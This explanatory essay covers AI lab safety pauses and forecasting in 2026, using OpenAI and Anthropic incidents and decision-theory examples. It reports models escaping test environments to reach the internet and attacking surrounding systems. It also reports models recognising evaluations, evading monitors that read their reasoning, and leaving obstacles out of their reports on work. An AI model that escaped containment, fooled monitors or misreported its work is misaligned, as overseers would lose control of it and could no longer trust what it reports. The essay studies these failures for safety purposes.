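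The incident also changed OpenAI's view of where the risks were. The company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

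This lesson differs from the one OpenAI described in 2023. OpenAI argued for gradual release mostly as a way to learn from how people use a model, and it mentioned only briefly that independent reviews might become important before training starts. The agents in July did their damage during a test, and gradual release gives no protection against harm that a model does before it is released.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, though it did not say that rating was likely. It paused some of the work on Astra because of this possibility and spent the next 25 days finding out more.

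According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of them might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and asked experts to assess the model on well-protected software. It concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The company planned to release the model anyway, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

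OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards were improving. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, inspired by the July incident, the models faced extremely hard or impossible tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

The second result is less reassuring if the model could tell it was being tested. Suppose a trustworthy model has a 95% chance of passing. If an untrustworthy one has only a 10% chance, a pass favours trustworthiness by 9.5 to 1. But if an untrustworthy model often recognises tests and behaves well in them, its chance of passing might be 70%, and the ratio drops to about 1.4 to 1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI released in September, was already highly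 aware of when it was being evaluated.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing the new security requirements. About three weeks later a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on 29 September. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and praised its ability to stay within its authorised scope. It now judged the next version not good enough at staying within scope. Anyone who had expected, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, that each new model would behave better than the last would have had to revise that view.

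### What has happened since October

The second pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that, during the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then closed. The company also said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

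This exercise was a better test of OpenAI's security than waiting for another incident. If no model escapes for a month, either the barriers are sound or no model has tried very hard. If agents are told to escape and can't, that is much stronger evidence that the barriers work. These agents escaped, so OpenAI learned that its improvements after July had left serious gaps.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses at OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The company has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised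 activity linked to its agents.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model succeeded in 53.5% of its attempts to exploit recent browser flaws in a test, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions and admits that they hinder some legitimate security research. The new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the cybersecurity work that OpenAI allows.

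GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, and thezvi quotes its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

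That last finding is awkward because one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was how the model "communicates back to the user" about the work it has done. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better at this than GPT-6.1 Astra was, even though it is worse than GPT-6 in one respect. If OpenAI had published a maximum acceptable rate of omissions before testing either model, outsiders could check whether both had been held to the same standard.

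### Anthropic's pledge and its pauses

In 2023 Anthropic made a firmer promise than OpenAI's, pledging in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of a model that lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning that summer after agents in its test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause as long as people followed its safety rules.

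A company without a pledge might still pause. But the old pledge was meant to stop development before inadequate safeguards led to harm, whereas in the summer Anthropic stopped only after its models had misbehaved.

Anthropic announced its next delay on 30 November. It had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

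Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to help develop more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The two numbers can be consistent, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law that made every company wait would set each of them back less. But the gap shows how far competition can pull a company's rules away from what its chief executive thinks best.

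*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or check when the work is good enough to continue. Anthropic also kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The post still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic mentioned one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This reasoning is sensible, because a company's claim is stronger evidence when making it falsely could harm the company.

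UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

### Flexible rules and commitments fixed in advance

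The best argument for flexible rules is that people who write rules in advance often worry about the wrong thing. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its Preparedness Framework. A company that had promised only to follow the framework as written could have done so and still missed part of the problem.

Tests also become outdated. A rule based on the benchmark on which Astra scored 100% would have relied on flaws the model might have seen before. A rule requiring a pause when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, reached 40 hours would be hard to apply, because METR can't reliably measure horizons that long with its current tasks.

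On the other hand, the people who revise a rule often have a strong interest in the result. Suppose a company gives a 10% chance that its next model is dangerously hard to control, and has decided to pause if that rises above 20%. In January its staff agree that an escape from a test environment would be five times as likely if the model was dangerous. In June a model escapes. A pause would be very expensive, and the staff find reasons to think that the escape was mostly due to a configuration error, so they lower the ratio from 5 to 1.2.

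| Likelihood ratio | New credence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5, chosen in January | 36% | Pause |
| 1.2, chosen in June | 12% | Continue |

The June figure may be right, since the staff know more about the escape than they did in January. But they would have been tempted to choose it even if it were wrong. With a written ratio, they at least have to explain what they have learned that justifies the change.

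Here too, free evidence can fail to help. Good's theorem assumes that the person who sees the evidence has the same aims as the person who decided to wait for it. A company that cares mostly about safety in January and mostly about its competitors in June may serve its January aims better by restricting its later choices in advance. If the commitment is clear, rivals also know what to expect and can match it, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

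A voluntary commitment restricts a company only until the company changes it, as Anthropic did in February. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure that all companies comply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of development more generally.

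OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wants limits on how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grows, but developers would always have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing a threshold.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and plans to publish its own results. Perplexity is precise, but reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI also proposes to use other tests, and the thresholds would depend heavily on which tests it chose.

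A company could also make its rules easier to tighten than to loosen. It might introduce a new precaution immediately, but remove one only after a notice period and an outside review. That would let it respond to surprises like the one in July while making convenient revisions harder. But useless precautions would also last longer.

### When outcomes are a poor guide

Gradual release depends on small problems appearing before large ones. If the first clear sign of a danger is a disaster, a company can't learn about it safely from experience. A long record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each release has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of 20 releases without one is 82% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower, so 20 safe releases favour the lower risk by only 1.2 to 1. Even this assumes that all 20 models are equally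 dangerous. If each is more capable than the last, the early releases are weaker evidence about the next one.

Near misses are therefore valuable. The July incident did harm, but much less than a more capable model might have done, and it revealed a weakness that years of safe releases might not have. A company discards its most useful evidence when it treats each near miss as proof that its safeguards prevented something worse.

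Learning from outcomes also works badly when a mistake in one direction costs far more than a mistake in the other. Consider a company planning a training run in which the cost of running the model is $100 million. Monitoring at OpenAI's estimated rate of 20% would add $20 million. The company gives a 5% chance that the model would otherwise break out and do $1 billion of damage, and assumes for simplicity that monitoring would prevent it. A precaution is worth its cost when

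credence × damage prevented > cost of the precaution

so here monitoring pays for itself at any credence above 20/1,000, or 2%.

| Chance of a breakout | Expected damage without monitoring | Cost of monitoring | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| 3% | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 2% | $20 million | $20 million | 0 |
| 1% | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

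Suppose the company tests the model and gets a reassuring result, one that is 1.7 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. The company's credence that the model is unsafe falls from 5% to 3%. This is a large relative drop, but the company should still monitor the run. A second, independent test with an equally reassuring result would lower the credence to about 1.8%, and monitoring would no longer be worthwhile.

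The answer depends equally on how well the precaution works and on the company's estimate of the damage. If monitoring would prevent only 60% of the expected damage, the break-even credence rises to 3.3%, and the fall from 5% to 3% does reverse the decision. If a breakout could cost $10 billion, full protection would be worth buying at any credence above 0.2%.

The company will probably never find out whether it decided well. At a credence of 5%, there is a 95% chance that nothing would have happened without monitoring, and the $20 million will then look wasted. But a manager who dropped every precaution that hadn't yet prevented a visible disaster would save money in most years and eventually lose far more.

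### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A warning can also turn out false because people act on it. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, summarises research by Juan Perdomo and colleagues on this problem, which they call performative prediction. For example, a crime forecast may change where the police patrol, which then changes the pattern of crime.

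Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident next year if nobody publishes a forecast. Companies respond to a published forecast by taking precautions, and the higher the forecast, the more they take. The actual chance becomes

actual chance = 30% − ½ × published chance

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22.5% | 0.180 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
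| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.150 |

Only a forecast of 20% stays correct after people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable. A forecaster who started at 30% and corrected herself each year would publish 15%, then 22.5%, then about 19%, getting closer to 20% each time.

The forecaster gets a better score by publishing 27.5% than by publishing the stable forecast, because 27.5% frightens companies into making incidents rarer, and rare events are easier to predict. The Brier score usually rewards people for stating what they believe, but here it rewards exaggeration. The drop in incidents would give a forecaster who cares more about safety than honesty another reason to exaggerate. If companies noticed the exaggeration, they would probably start to ignore her.

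Sometimes no stable forecast exists. Jessica explains that the method for finding one may fail if a small change in the forecast produces a large change in behaviour. Suppose a company pauses whenever the published chance of an event is at least 20%, and a pause cuts the actual chance from 30% to 5%. Any single number the forecaster publishes will then be wrong, because the company continues and the chance is 30% if the forecaster publishes less than 20%, but the company pauses and the chance is 5% if the forecaster publishes 20% or more.

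She can avoid this by publishing two conditional forecasts, 30% if the company continues and 5% if it pauses. These are also more useful to the company, because the difference between them is her estimate of what a pause would achieve. But nobody can score the forecast for the option the company doesn't choose.

Forecasts of what a model can do are easier to check than forecasts of harm, because precautions can prevent the harm that was forecast. When OpenAI warned in August that Astra might be Critical, it tightened security. This didn't make the model any less capable, so OpenAI could check the warning three weeks later.

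A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If every AI company expects its rivals to keep going whatever the danger, each has less reason to slow down, and their expectations prove correct. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Public, verifiable pauses could weaken this effect by giving companies better evidence about one another.

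### Getting forecasts into decisions

Good forecasts often have little effect on decision-makers. In June, Tetlock, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, discussed this problem (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

Experts like to use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. In the monitoring example, even 20% would easily justify the precaution, but the phrase would be useless if a precaution were worthwhile only above 50%. Tetlock said that well-known experts have little incentive to be more precise, because a wrong numerical forecast can damage their status and a correct one rarely improves it.

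Another reason is that forecasters often answer questions that nobody needs answered. Karger said that researchers tend to start from the academic literature, and recommended starting from questions that policymakers care about. A forecast can improve a decision only if some possible answer would change that decision. The company in the monitoring example needs to know whether the chance of a breakout is above 2%, so it gains nothing from an expensive study that can only distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance.

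Before asking for a forecast, the person in charge can write down the options, the probability at which she would switch from one to another, and the date by which she must choose. The forecaster then gives a separate forecast for each option. For example, the question "Will there be a serious AI incident in 2027?" becomes "How likely is a serious incident if we release this model in January, and how likely if we wait until March?"

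The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to choose proxy questions on a similar principle. The institute asks experts which earlier events would most change their view of a distant outcome, then estimates how informative each answer would be. This avoids questions that are easy to score but have little bearing on the outcome, though it depends on the experts' own conditional probabilities.

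Kayyem argued that disasters will happen, so officials should judge their decisions by how much harm those decisions prevent. If a disaster kills 4,000 people when it could have killed 100,000, the preparations worked. This is a fairer standard than whether the disaster happened, but it requires an estimate of how many people would have died without the preparations. Officials who make that estimate afterwards have a reason to choose a high number, so the estimate would be more convincing if they had written it down beforehand.

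She also wanted a person to remain responsible for the final decision, however good the forecasts become. In OpenAI's monitoring, for example, staff make the judgment but have a set rule to follow if they remain unsure. Automated systems look for dangerous behaviour and alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
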